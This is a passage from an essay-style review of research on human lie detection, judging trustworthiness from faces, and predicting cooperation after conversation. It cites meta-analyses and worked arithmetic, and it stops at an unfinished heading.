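*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, describes the damage that concealment can do. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. If enough people do this, each may think that almost everyone else is content, and an arrangement that most people dislike can last for decades.

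Suppose all ten members of a board privately think that the chairman's plan will fail. One will object whatever happens. Two will object once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine objectors. The first member objects, nobody joins him, and the plan goes ahead. If one of the two members who needed two objectors had needed only one, she would have joined him, and the others would have followed one by one until all ten had objected. The members' private opinions of the plan are the same in both cases.

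This helps explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Kuran cites a survey in East Germany, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, on whether people had thought a year earlier that there would be a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said they had, and 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The true share who expected it may be even lower than 5 per cent, because people who misremember their expectations usually think they knew all along.

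Kuran's argument is a reason not to hide opinions from an audience, but it is a stronger reason to hide them from an authority. The board members conceal their views because the chairman can see who objects. In a secret ballot, he would learn that all ten opposed his plan but would not know whom to punish.

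## Whether strangers can tell lies from truths

People who hide their opinions from a chairman count on him not to see through them, whereas Frank's theory requires that honest people can usually see through cheats. Psychologists have tested how well strangers see through one another mainly by asking them to tell lies from truths. This tests only one kind of reading, like judging whether the man's boiler has really broken rather than whether he will repay the loan.

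### The standard experiment

A researcher films students describing what they did last weekend, after telling half of them to make it up. Other students watch the clips and call each one true or false. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents on experiments like this, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each by a different speaker, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges were strangers to the speakers and had no special training or equipment.

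On average, judges told lies from truths correctly 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. The average varied little from one study to another. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges scored above 60 per cent, and the best group scored 73 per cent. The extreme scores came mostly from small tests, in which luck matters more. In the largest test, 161 people made 10,304 judgements and got 54.3 per cent of them right.

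In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists judged the same statements as people without their experience, and were no more accurate. In a second analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo looked for gifted individuals and found that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. A few people will still score high by luck. If 1,000 people each had a 54 per cent chance of judging any statement correctly, about 23 of them would get at least 13 out of 16 right.

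### Near chance, and also a medium effect

Bond and DePaulo also report people's ability to tell lies from truths as a standardised effect of about 0.40, which is larger than roughly 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. This sounds much more impressive than the percentage of correct judgements, but both descriptions are fair, because the standardised effect also depends on how much judges' scores vary.

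Suppose each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, and judges on average believe 54 per cent of the truths and 46 per cent of the lies, a difference of 8 percentage points. Even equally skilled judges will differ by luck, and over eight statements the typical spread is about 18 points. Dividing 8 by 18 gives an effect size of about 0.45. If each judge heard 32 truths and 32 lies, the spread would halve and the effect size would double to about 0.9, even though the judges were no better at spotting lies.

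A researcher can therefore be confident that people do slightly better than guessing, but someone deciding whether to believe a stranger should pay more attention to the 54 per cent. As the earlier table of accuracy measures shows, a single cue that differed by only 0.2 between liars and truth-tellers would be enough to produce 54 per cent, so the 0.40 doesn't measure how much the two groups differ.

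### Weak cues or wrong beliefs

In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. Liars tended to speak in a higher voice, give fewer details and tell less plausible stories, but the differences were mostly small. Avoiding eye contact, which many people think is a sign of lying, was not a cue. Nearly three quarters of the 158 cues had no connection with lying, according to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026). *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median standardised difference of 0.10 across 88 cues, which means that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96 per cent on a typical cue.

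Judges might therefore do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated these explanations using a method called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. In simplified form, it treats a judge's accuracy, measured as a correlation, as the product of three numbers:

- how well the observable cues predict lying
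- how consistently the judge follows cues
- how closely the cues that sway the judge match the ones that predict lying

Suppose these are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives an accuracy of about 0.22. Teaching the judge exactly which cues to use would raise the last number to 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.24. If liars behaved distinctively enough to double the first number, accuracy would double too.

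Hartwig and Bond found that the cues people use to judge whether someone is lying closely match the cues that actually accompany lying. Liars give fewer details than truth-tellers (a correlation of −0.20 between lying and detail), and judges tend to suspect people who give few details (−0.37). Eye contact influenced judges much less (−0.15), even though people say they look for it. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that they struggle to detect lies mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly.

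People's intuitions therefore seem better than their explicit beliefs. When Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people how much detail liars give, 35 per cent said less than truth-tellers and 37 per cent said more. Participants who knew more about which features of a story indicate lying found true stories slightly more credible, but were no better at recognising false ones.

Honest people can also look guilty. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as anxious and ashamed. Most liars feel little of this, while an honest person who badly needs to be believed may look very anxious. A man who hates asking for money for his boiler would have this problem. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges believed 57 per cent of statements from speakers with no special reason to want to be believed, and 53 per cent from speakers who had one.

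### Cues that fail on new cases

Some of the weak cues may not be real. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show that small studies and publication bias could have greatly exaggerated the reported differences between liars and truth-tellers. Suppose the true standardised difference on some cue is 0.1 and a study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The result will be statistically significant only if the study finds a difference of at least 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, readers will think the cue is more than six times as strong as it is. Luke concluded that researchers could not tell which of the reported cues were real. If he is right, judges have even less to go on than Hartwig and Bond supposed, which strengthens their explanation.

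A common reply is that students in laboratories have no reason to be nervous about their lies, so they show no signs of lying. In *Cry Me a River* (2012), ten Brinke and Porter analysed footage of people with much more at stake, who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. Some of them had murdered that relative. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, which uses appeals of this kind, explains that researchers count an appeal as deceptive only if a court later convicted the speaker on strong physical evidence, such as DNA or possession of the murder weapon.

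In an earlier set of appeals, four signs together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words, and tentative language such as "maybe") distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 90 per cent accuracy. *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025, *Law and Human Behavior*) tested the same signs on new appeals. Some signs appeared again, but overall the four did no better than chance, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. Publication bias can't explain the failure, because the retest was a registered report: the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results.

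The most likely explanation is that the original rule partly reflected chance features of the first set of cases. If several murderers in a small sample happen to smile a lot, smiling will look like a sign of guilt until someone tests it on other people. Some liars may still give themselves away under pressure. In *Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations*, Markey, Feeney and colleagues (2022) rated 82 emergency calls about homicides on 86 cues and found that deceptive callers tended to seem more nervous, moody and self-dramatizing. But with 86 cues, about four would reach the usual level of significance by chance alone. Since the rule drawn from televised appeals failed, a new cue deserves little trust until it has also worked on new cases.

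### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argues in his truth-default theory that people normally presume a statement is honest without assessing whether it is. They start to doubt it only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. He thinks this presumption is useful because it lets people communicate efficiently.

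The presumption produces a truth bias, meaning that people judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, so they recognise truths better than lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges believed about 56 per cent of statements although half were false, and people judging someone they were talking to believed about 65 per cent. The bias may be larger in everyday life, where no experimenter prompts people to consider whether a statement is a lie.

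More suspicious judges catch more lies but also reject more truths, so suspicion mostly replaces one kind of mistake with another. Across studies, accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53.

The harm done by each kind of mistake depends on how common lies are. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, and judges them as accurately as the average participant. She correctly believes 549 of the 900 truths and correctly rejects 47 of the 100 lies, so she is right 59.6 per cent of the time. But she also rejects 351 truths, so only 47 of the 398 statements she calls false, or about 12 per cent, are lies. If she believed everything, she would be right 90 per cent of the time.

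The same arithmetic gives very different results for other proportions of lies:

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct judgements | Share of suspected lies that are lies | Correct if she believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 10% |

In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, 343 of the 384 groups of judges heard equal numbers of lies and truths, as in the third row. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data using truth-default theory and considers what this even split implies. One implication is that truth bias looks like a defect in the laboratory, though it would serve people well wherever most statements are honest.

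The table assumes that people are equally suspicious everywhere, which they probably aren't. A buyer is more wary of a stranger selling watches in a car park than of a librarian. Liars can also choose where to lie, and Bond and DePaulo point out that they should prefer places where people are trusting. A suspicion right only 12 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on if checking is easy. A householder who doubts a roofer's story loses little by ringing a previous customer, but her doubt alone wouldn't justify calling the police.

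### Judging only the amount of detail

Verschuere and colleagues tried to improve people's judgements by having them assess a single feature of each account and ignore the rest. In their first study, students read handwritten accounts of what people said they had done on a university campus in the previous 15 minutes. Some writers were telling the truth, while others had just stolen an exam paper in a mock theft and were inventing an alibi. Readers who judged whether each account was honest could not tell the true ones from the false ones, but those who judged only how easily someone could check the details gave the true accounts much higher scores. Later studies had similar success when readers judged the amount of detail instead.

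The best result came from live interviews with 44 people, about half of whom were lying. Four interviewers rated each account for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They judged 79 per cent of the people correctly, including 91 per cent of the honest ones and 67 per cent of the liars. With so few interviews, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 89 per cent. In two larger studies, judges who considered only detail were right 59 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 54 and 59 per cent for those who considered several cues.

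*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the comparison with 549 new participants. Judges who rated detail and had an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict were right 67 per cent of the time, much as before. Judges who considered four cues were right 64 per cent of the time, and those who rated detail without an explicit rule were right 62 per cent of the time. The results therefore support the earlier accuracy figure more strongly than the claim that one cue is better than several. Concentrating on what people say and having a fixed rule for deciding seem to help, but an unaided stranger usually lacks such a rule.

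The rule also works only when truth-tellers have something specific to remember and are willing to describe it. A man who truthfully says he spent the evening asleep on his sofa has few details to offer. Verschuere and colleagues add that in their studies the experimenters told people to lie, and that liars with more at stake might add more details to their stories.

### Asking questions and checking facts

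An interviewer, unlike a judge watching a video, can influence what the speaker says. One approach is to make lying more mentally demanding, for example by asking questions the liar won't have prepared for. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the accuracy of this approach at 60 per cent, or 55 per cent after correcting for publication bias, so it adds little.

Interviewers do much better when they have evidence. Suppose a detective has video of a man beside a briefcase that someone later stole. If he is the thief and she shows him the video at the start, he can invent an innocent reason for being there. If she first asks him to describe his afternoon, he may deny going near the briefcase and contradict the video, whereas an innocent man will probably mention it. In 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this technique, called strategic use of evidence, with 82 Swedish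 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Of those who had learned the technique, 85 per cent judged their suspect correctly, compared with 56 per cent of the others. This was a single study of a staged crime, but the reason for the improvement is clear. The detective can compare the man's story with a fact he doesn't know she has, so she doesn't have to notice anything odd about his manner.

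Knowing the circumstances can help people tell lies from truths even without an interview. A man who claims to have bought milk on Sunday from a shop that was closed that day is lying or mistaken, however relaxed he looks. J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave some judges relevant background on the situations speakers described. Those judges were right 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for judges without the background.

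Skilled questioning has produced the highest scores. In one common experiment, people play a trivia game for a prize, and an accomplice of the experimenter encourages them to cheat while nobody else is in the room. An interviewer then tries to find out who cheated. Levine and colleagues reported in 2014 that one expert interviewer was right in all 33 of his interviews, and that five others were right in 98 per cent of 89 interviews. Students who watched some of those 89 interviews were right 94 per cent of the time, because the interviewers had drawn out information, often including confessions, that made the truth plain to anyone watching.

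Such results depend on the interviewer and the setting. *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment* describes a version of the game with 243 players and professional interviewers. The interviewers obtained confessions from 58 per cent of liars when the experimenter had authorised the lie and 79 per cent when he hadn't, but their overall accuracy ranged from 45 to 67 per cent. A suspect facing prison also has far more reason to keep denying a crime than a player has to deny cheating in a trivia game.

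### Training and software

Many companies offer to teach people to read liars' body language. Levine (2018) describes this industry sceptically, and the evidence on cues gives little reason to expect such courses to work. Valerie Hauch and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies of training and found a small to medium improvement. Training people to analyse the content of a statement helped more than training them to watch behaviour. But trainees became better at catching lies without becoming better at recognising truths. If only 10 per cent of statements were lies, and training raised the share of lies caught by the woman in the earlier example from 47 to 57 per cent, her suspicions would be right 14 per cent of the time instead of 12.

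Software can look for patterns in transcripts that a listener would miss. Early researchers counted individual words, but *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, reports that three of the five main measures had no reliable connection with lying: references to oneself, words for negative emotions, and variety of vocabulary.

Newer programs learn from large numbers of statements that researchers already know to be true or false. Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere (2021) collected 1,640 true and false statements about people's plans, and their program classified them with 69 per cent accuracy. When human judges could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It was right nearly 80 per cent of the time on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but did little better than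 chance on a kind it hadn't seen. This resembles what happened with the televised appeals. A program can learn from thousands of labelled examples, which no stranger has, but it may learn only how people lie in one particular exercise.

### What the 54 per cent measures

The 54 per cent average measures how well strangers judge someone's honesty from about a minute of speech and behaviour, without asking questions or checking facts. More than half the groups of speakers in Bond and DePaulo's analysis had no special incentive to be believed, and only 12 per cent of the groups of judges had any incentive to be accurate. Critics often blame the low scores on these conditions, but Bond and DePaulo also found scores within a few points of 50 per cent in studies of serious lies, and even of lies between people who had known each other for years.

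If people could read intentions to cooperate only as well as they spot lies, this ability would support very little cooperation. In Gauthier's model, an accuracy of 54 per cent is enough only when the receiver of a favour gains about ten times what the giver loses and nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator. But people may be better or worse at predicting cooperation than at spotting lies.

The experiments also remove information that people use outside the laboratory. Researchers decide who will lie, so judges can't use the fact that some people lie much more than others or have more to gain by it. Judges must also decide at once. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues that asked people how they had discovered real lies. The people asked seldom mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. Most discoveries took days, weeks or months, and involved physical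 evidence or other people.

Such memories are imperfect evidence because they leave out lies that nobody discovered. A later replication also gave a less clear result. According to the Replication Atlas entry for *Police Detection of Deception*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked people how lies are discovered in general and how they had caught a particular one. People mentioned outside evidence more often for the particular lie, but they still mentioned the liar's behaviour most often.

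## Whether a face shows who can be trusted

Someone who can't tell whether a stranger is lying may still think he has an honest face. That is a judgement about his lasting disposition, and people can make it before he speaks. Psychologists study such judgements with still photographs, which leave out voice, movement and conversation. People judge the faces very quickly and agree with each other to some extent, but neither fact shows that they are right.

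### How quickly people judge

In 2006, Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness. After 100 milliseconds, people made much the same judgements as others who had no time limit. Extra time mainly made them more confident. According to *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* (2025), a later experiment found that judgements of trustworthiness made after only 33 milliseconds matched other people's impressions better than chance. This result does not show that the judgements matched how the people in the photographs behaved.

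### How far people agree

Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, asked 55 people to describe faces in their own words, then had 327 others rate faces with neutral expressions on the traits mentioned most often. They used principal components analysis to look for a few scales underlying these overlapping ratings. One scale, running from a bad general impression to a good one, accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between faces. Another, which reflected how dominant a face looked, accounted for 18 per cent.

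Ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.92 with the general impression, even when Oosterhof and Todorov left those ratings out of the analysis that produced the scale. So people who say a face looks trustworthy may mean little more than that they like how it looks.

Benedict Jones and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 11,570 people in 41 countries. They found the same two scales across the world's regions when they used the original method, but much less similarity when they used a method that allowed the scales to be correlated.

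Oosterhof and Todorov's average ratings were very reliable, scoring above 0.90 on a measure that runs up to 1. But reliable averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. *Decoding the language of first impressions* reports agreement of only 0.26 to 0.44 for ratings of 2,222 faces on traits including trustworthiness. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.26, the average ratings of 30 people will correlate at about 0.91 with those of another 30, because individual quirks largely cancel out.

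### Matching photographs with conduct

To find out whether such opinions are right, researchers need to know how the people in the photographs behave. They often use a trust game, in which one player can send money to another. The researchers increase the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. Researchers photograph the receivers and show the pictures to other people, who decide whether to send money or predict how much each receiver returned.

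Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, ran two experiments in Zurich. Senders could keep 10 Swiss francs or send them to a receiver, who would get 30. The 31 receivers had each said in advance, over five rounds, how much they would give back. Nine never returned anything, and the average return was 6.78 francs, so senders usually lost money if they sent it.

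In the first experiment, 56 people saw the receivers' faces, with neutral expressions and hair and clothing cropped out. They sent money about 54 per cent of the time, and more often to people they thought looked trustworthy, but they barely favoured those who returned more. If one receiver had a 50 per cent chance of getting the money, another who returned about 7 francs more had a 51 per cent chance. Counting only the 10 francs at stake in each round, senders earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds. They would have earned about 260 by deciding at random and 310 by never sending anything.

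Senders might have been acting out of politeness rather than trust, so in the second experiment Jaeger and colleagues paid 266 people to predict what each receiver returned. When the amounts two receivers returned differed by 7 francs, predictions differed by only about 0.04 francs. Pictures that included hair and clothing didn't help. More confident people were no more accurate in these experiments. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) links confidence in judging faces with faith in one's intuition.

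Jaeger and colleagues calculated that the first experiment's results favoured there being no relationship between looks and conduct by about 34 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence, because the 1,736 decisions concerned only 31 faces. If the true correlation were 0.14, samples of 31 people would often produce correlations anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. The experiments are good evidence that faces are not very informative, but they can't rule out a weak relationship.

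### Evidence of some accuracy

Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2012), however, reported five trust-game studies in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* in which people could detect trustworthiness from faces. They did so without effort, and more intelligent people were no better at it. Adding hair and clothing to the pictures made people less accurate, apparently because they relied more on conscious judgement, yet most people preferred those pictures. Jaeger and colleagues put the accuracy in this and similar research at about 55 per cent.

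The conditions under which people judge faces accurately have varied suspiciously between studies. Bonnefon and colleagues found accuracy only with cropped pictures, and more of it for women's faces. In 2013, Arnaud Tognetti and colleagues found it with uncropped pictures, for men's faces but not women's. If researchers test men's and women's faces separately, with both kinds of picture, they have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one falsely significant result even if faces reveal nothing. Several later studies can't count as independent confirmation because they reused the same photographs, and some deliberately selected the ones that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

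In *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information*, Little, Jones and colleagues blended photographs of the people who said they were most likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and separately blended photographs of those who said they were least likely to. People thought the blended cooperators looked more cooperative, and a second study found some accuracy with individual faces too. But blending removes most individual differences, so a faint pattern is much easier to see than in any one face. Also, the people in the photographs had only said how they would behave.

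Efferson and Vogt (2013), in *Viewing men's faces does not lead to accurate predictions of trustworthiness*, photographed men who had played a game similar to the trust game, then asked other people to guess what the men had actually done. The guessers beat chance by assuming that most of the men had repaid trust, but seeing the men's faces didn't improve the guesses. Some guessers would have earned more by ignoring the pictures.

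Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz concluded in *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?* (2017) that people can detect cooperators slightly better than chance after meeting them or watching them on video, but find it harder from pictures.

### Choosing between two strangers

The best single estimate comes from *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), which combined the results of earlier studies. Across faces, it found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were.

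Suppose a woman has to leave her money with one of two strangers, and chooses the one whom most people think looks more trustworthy. If looks and trustworthiness both follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between them, her chance of choosing the more trustworthy person is:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

When r is 0.14, its arcsine is about 0.1405 radians. Dividing that by π gives 0.045, and adding the 0.5 expected by chance gives 0.545, so she will choose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time. In 100 such choices, she would get four or five more right than she would by tossing a coin.

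She would do worse if she relied on her own impression instead of the average of many people's. If her ratings correlate with other people's at 0.26 to 0.44, and her personal quirks don't help her judge who can be trusted, she will be right only 52 or 53 per cent of the time.

The formula also implies that if a correlation of 0.14 held among the Zurich receivers, choosing the more trustworthy-looking of two would bring back only about half a franc more than choosing at random. Even the most trustworthy-looking of all 31 would return about 8.80 francs on average, less than the 10 francs sent. Foo and colleagues think such modest accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

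They also report a larger figure, 0.27, for whether people judging faces do better than chance. This shouldn't go into the formula, because it describes how well the judges did and not the link between looks and conduct. Accuracy was higher for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or repaying money.

Choosing between two people can also be easier than judging one. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men shown photographs of two women picked the faithful one more often than they would have by chance, but they couldn't rate the women accurately one at a time. A lender usually has to judge applicants one at a time.

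Mimics are a problem here too, since a selfish man can be born with facial features that look honest. Frank's theory is about emotions, which a photograph of a neutral face doesn't show, so the evidence here counts more against judging character from facial structure than against his theory.

### Why people agree without being accurate

People may agree about which faces look trustworthy because they all make the same mistake. Oosterhof and Todorov used ratings of 300 computer-generated faces to work out which changes in shape make a face look more or less trustworthy, then exaggerated those changes. Faces at the untrustworthy extreme looked angry, and those at the trustworthy extreme looked happy. The researchers suggest that people overextend a useful ability to read emotional expressions. Noticing that a man is angry can help someone avoid a fight, but a man whose mouth naturally turns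 down may look slightly angry all his life, and the shape of his mouth isn't evidence of whether he repays loans.

Familiarity may also affect how trustworthy a face looks. In *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that people rated faces with more distinctive shapes as less trustworthy. People who grew up seeing similar faces will tend to agree about which ones are unusual, but an unusual face shape is not evidence of dishonesty.

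People can learn such associations quickly. In *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, researchers taught people that some Greebles, which are computer-generated objects, were more trustworthy than others. People then applied what they had learned to Greebles they had never seen, even when each appeared for only a tenth of a second. Greebles have no character, so fast and consistent impressions can come entirely from training. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* argues that people learn to connect faces with traits in broadly the same way. For example, films that keep giving villains the same kind of face could teach a whole audience the same prejudice.

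Strangers' impressions of a person also depend on which photograph they see. CCD's *Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions* describes research in which a person's expression affected impressions as much as who the person was. Someone might therefore trust a man in his holiday photograph and distrust the same man in his passport photograph. Most trust-game studies use one picture of each person, taken with a neutral expression, which makes faces seem more consistent than they are in ordinary life.

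### Trusting a face despite the record

People act on these impressions when money is at stake. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012), 15 participants received 100 virtual pounds in each of 40 rounds. They could invest any of it in partners represented by computer-generated faces, and they wrongly believed the partners were real. They invested 42 per cent more in trustworthy-looking partners than in untrustworthy-looking ones (an average of 62 pounds compared with 44). In another group, who had £5 of real money to invest and were paid for one round chosen at random, the difference was 40 per cent.

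In another experiment, participants could see how often each partner had repaid people in the past. Rationally, they should have ignored the partner's face, but they invested 6 per cent more in trustworthy-looking partners. The record mattered far more. They invested 67 pounds in partners with good records and 21 pounds in those with bad ones, while changing the face shifted the average by less than 3 pounds. So good information can make the bias small, though it doesn't remove it, which matters for lenders and for judges setting bail.

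People may also continue to trust trustworthy-looking partners more while they learn how those partners behave. *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation* (2026) reports this pattern among participants who cared more about others' gains, regardless of how likely the partners were to repay them.

### Whether people become what they look like

A boy with an honest-looking face may grow up with teachers who believe him and shopkeepers who don't watch him. If being treated this way leads him to think of himself as honest and behave accordingly, people will have made their impression of him true by acting on it.

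In *Internalized Impressions*, Slepian and Ames (2016) tested this idea with 90 business students. They photographed the students with neutral expressions and had 30 people online rate each face for trustworthiness. Two days later, each student played a game with ten classmates in turn. In each round, the students drew a card and chose whether to lie about it. A student got 10 points for a true claim that the classmate believed and 20 for a false one.

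Students whose faces looked more trustworthy told the truth more often, with a correlation of 0.22. Someone who chose the more trustworthy-looking of two students would pick the more honest one about 57 per cent of the time. The trustworthy-looking students also expected their classmates to trust them more. Students who expected more trust were more likely to plan to be honest, and those who planned to be honest generally were.

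This fits the idea that people live up to others' expectations, but only weakly supports it. The link between faces and honesty only just reached statistical significance, and students' expectations and plans accounted for less than a third of it. Slepian and Ames also asked about expectations just before the game and had no record of how people had treated the students growing up. A student might expect to be trusted because he is already honest and his classmates know it.

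People also sometimes behave contrary to what their faces suggest. Students with baby-like faces told the truth more often in this game, but Leslie Zebrowitz and colleagues reported in 1998 that some groups of baby-faced boys were more likely to be delinquent than their mature-looking peers. They suggested that these boys may be reacting against how people treat them. A better test would follow children for years and record how adults treat them and how they behave.

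## Whether conversation and emotional expression reveal who will cooperate

An experiment in which strangers talk, predict who will cooperate, and then play for money tests Frank's theory more fairly than one that uses neutral photographs.

### Thirty minutes of talk

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran such a test in 1993 with 99 students who had not met before. The students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding, and their partners would not learn what they had chosen. The payoffs were those of the cap game, in dollars. Each student predicted what both partners would do, for a total of 198 predictions.

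Students cooperated about 74 per cent of the time. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81 per cent did. Of those they expected to defect, 57 per cent did, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26 per cent. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Student predicted cooperation** | 130 | 31 |
| **Student predicted defection** | 16 | 21 |

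The students were right 151 times, or 76 per cent of the time. If they had predicted defection just as often but at random, they would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, so they had learned something from the conversation. But a student who predicted that everyone would cooperate would have been right 74 per cent of the time. The students recognised 89 per cent of the cooperators and only 40 per cent of the defectors.

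What they learned was worth little at these stakes. A student who means to cooperate gets $2 if her partner cooperates and nothing if her partner defects. Picking a partner she expects to cooperate raises her chance of getting a cooperator from 74 to 81 per cent, which is worth 14 cents. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, the same half hour would be worth $140.

### Repeating the experiment

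Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, report three new studies of this kind and reanalyse an earlier one by Jeannette Brosig. They measure accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell cooperators from defectors.

| Study | Conversation | Predictions | Odds ratio |
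|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 10 minutes, in pairs | 394 | 2.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes, in groups of three or four | 168 | 0.9 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes, in groups of three | 167 | 2.2 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or groups of three | 283 | 4.0 |

The original result was stronger than any of these, since its counts give a ratio of about 5.5 before any adjustment for students who made two predictions each. Sparks and colleagues combined all five studies with one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues and got a ratio of 2.19, with a 95 per cent range from 1.34 to 3.57. If people misjudge cooperators and defectors at the same rate, that ratio means they judge about 60 per cent of each group correctly.

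That is better than the 54 per cent average for spotting lies, and these players had a reason to deceive. But the results of the six studies varied much more than chance would explain, so their average may not apply well to any particular kind of conversation. In study 3, players also knew that their partners would learn their choices. Leaving that study out lowers the combined ratio slightly, to 1.99.

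All these analyses leave out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would make people look more accurate. Leaving them out makes sense for testing whether people can detect defectors who try to hide their intentions, but in ordinary life an open refusal is useful information too.

### When nobody mentions the game

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) got a very different result in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. They had 105 students chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three, and told them about the game only afterwards. Each student could then keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive $6.

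Students cooperated 66 per cent of the time. When they guessed how each partner had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance. They would have been right 136 times if they had always guessed cooperation. They seem to have based their guesses on their own choices, since 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to that partner.

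Other people watched the conversations on video and guessed who would cooperate. Those who didn't know about the game while watching were right 228 times out of 409, when chance would have given about 210. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and came entirely from people watching the opposite sex, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. The viewers also didn't agree with one another about who would cooperate, whereas strangers do agree somewhat about which faces look trustworthy.

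Some defectors may also make a good impression. Students with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a readiness to manipulate people, were more likely to defect against partners who had often interrupted them. Yet in one analysis, which controlled for each guesser's own choice, partners expected students with more of these traits to cooperate more. This result did not hold in every version of the analysis and needs to be replicated, but it is consistent with mimics being good at charming people.

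David DeSteno and colleagues reported in 2012 that people could predict their partners' choices in an unannounced game. In their experiment, strangers who had talked face to face made more accurate predictions than those who had chatted online. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands or face gave less to their partners. In a second experiment, people expected a robot to be less generous when it made these gestures.

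Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures in their recordings and found that they predicted neither who defected nor who participants guessed would defect. They give several possible reasons, including that people in a group of three may not direct their gestures at either partner. They also point out that DeSteno and colleagues chose the four from a list of twelve because those four matched people's generosity. Twelve gestures can form more than 4,000 combinations, so at least one would probably match by chance. The robot experiment shows that observers react to the gestures, but it does not show that the gestures predict how people will behave.

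Very short recordings also reveal little about who will cooperate. Researchers filmed 94 students for two or three seconds just before they chose whether to split some money or try to take it all. People online then guessed what each student had chosen after seeing the clip, a photograph, a label giving the student's gender, or only an identification number. Across these conditions, they correctly identified 60 per cent of the cooperators and 45 per cent of the defectors. Women had cooperated more often than men, and seeing a face helped no more than knowing the student's gender. Guessers were more accurate in every condition when they predicted a second round and knew what had happened in the first, so even one round of someone's record was more useful than a glimpse of their face.

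### Judging a promise

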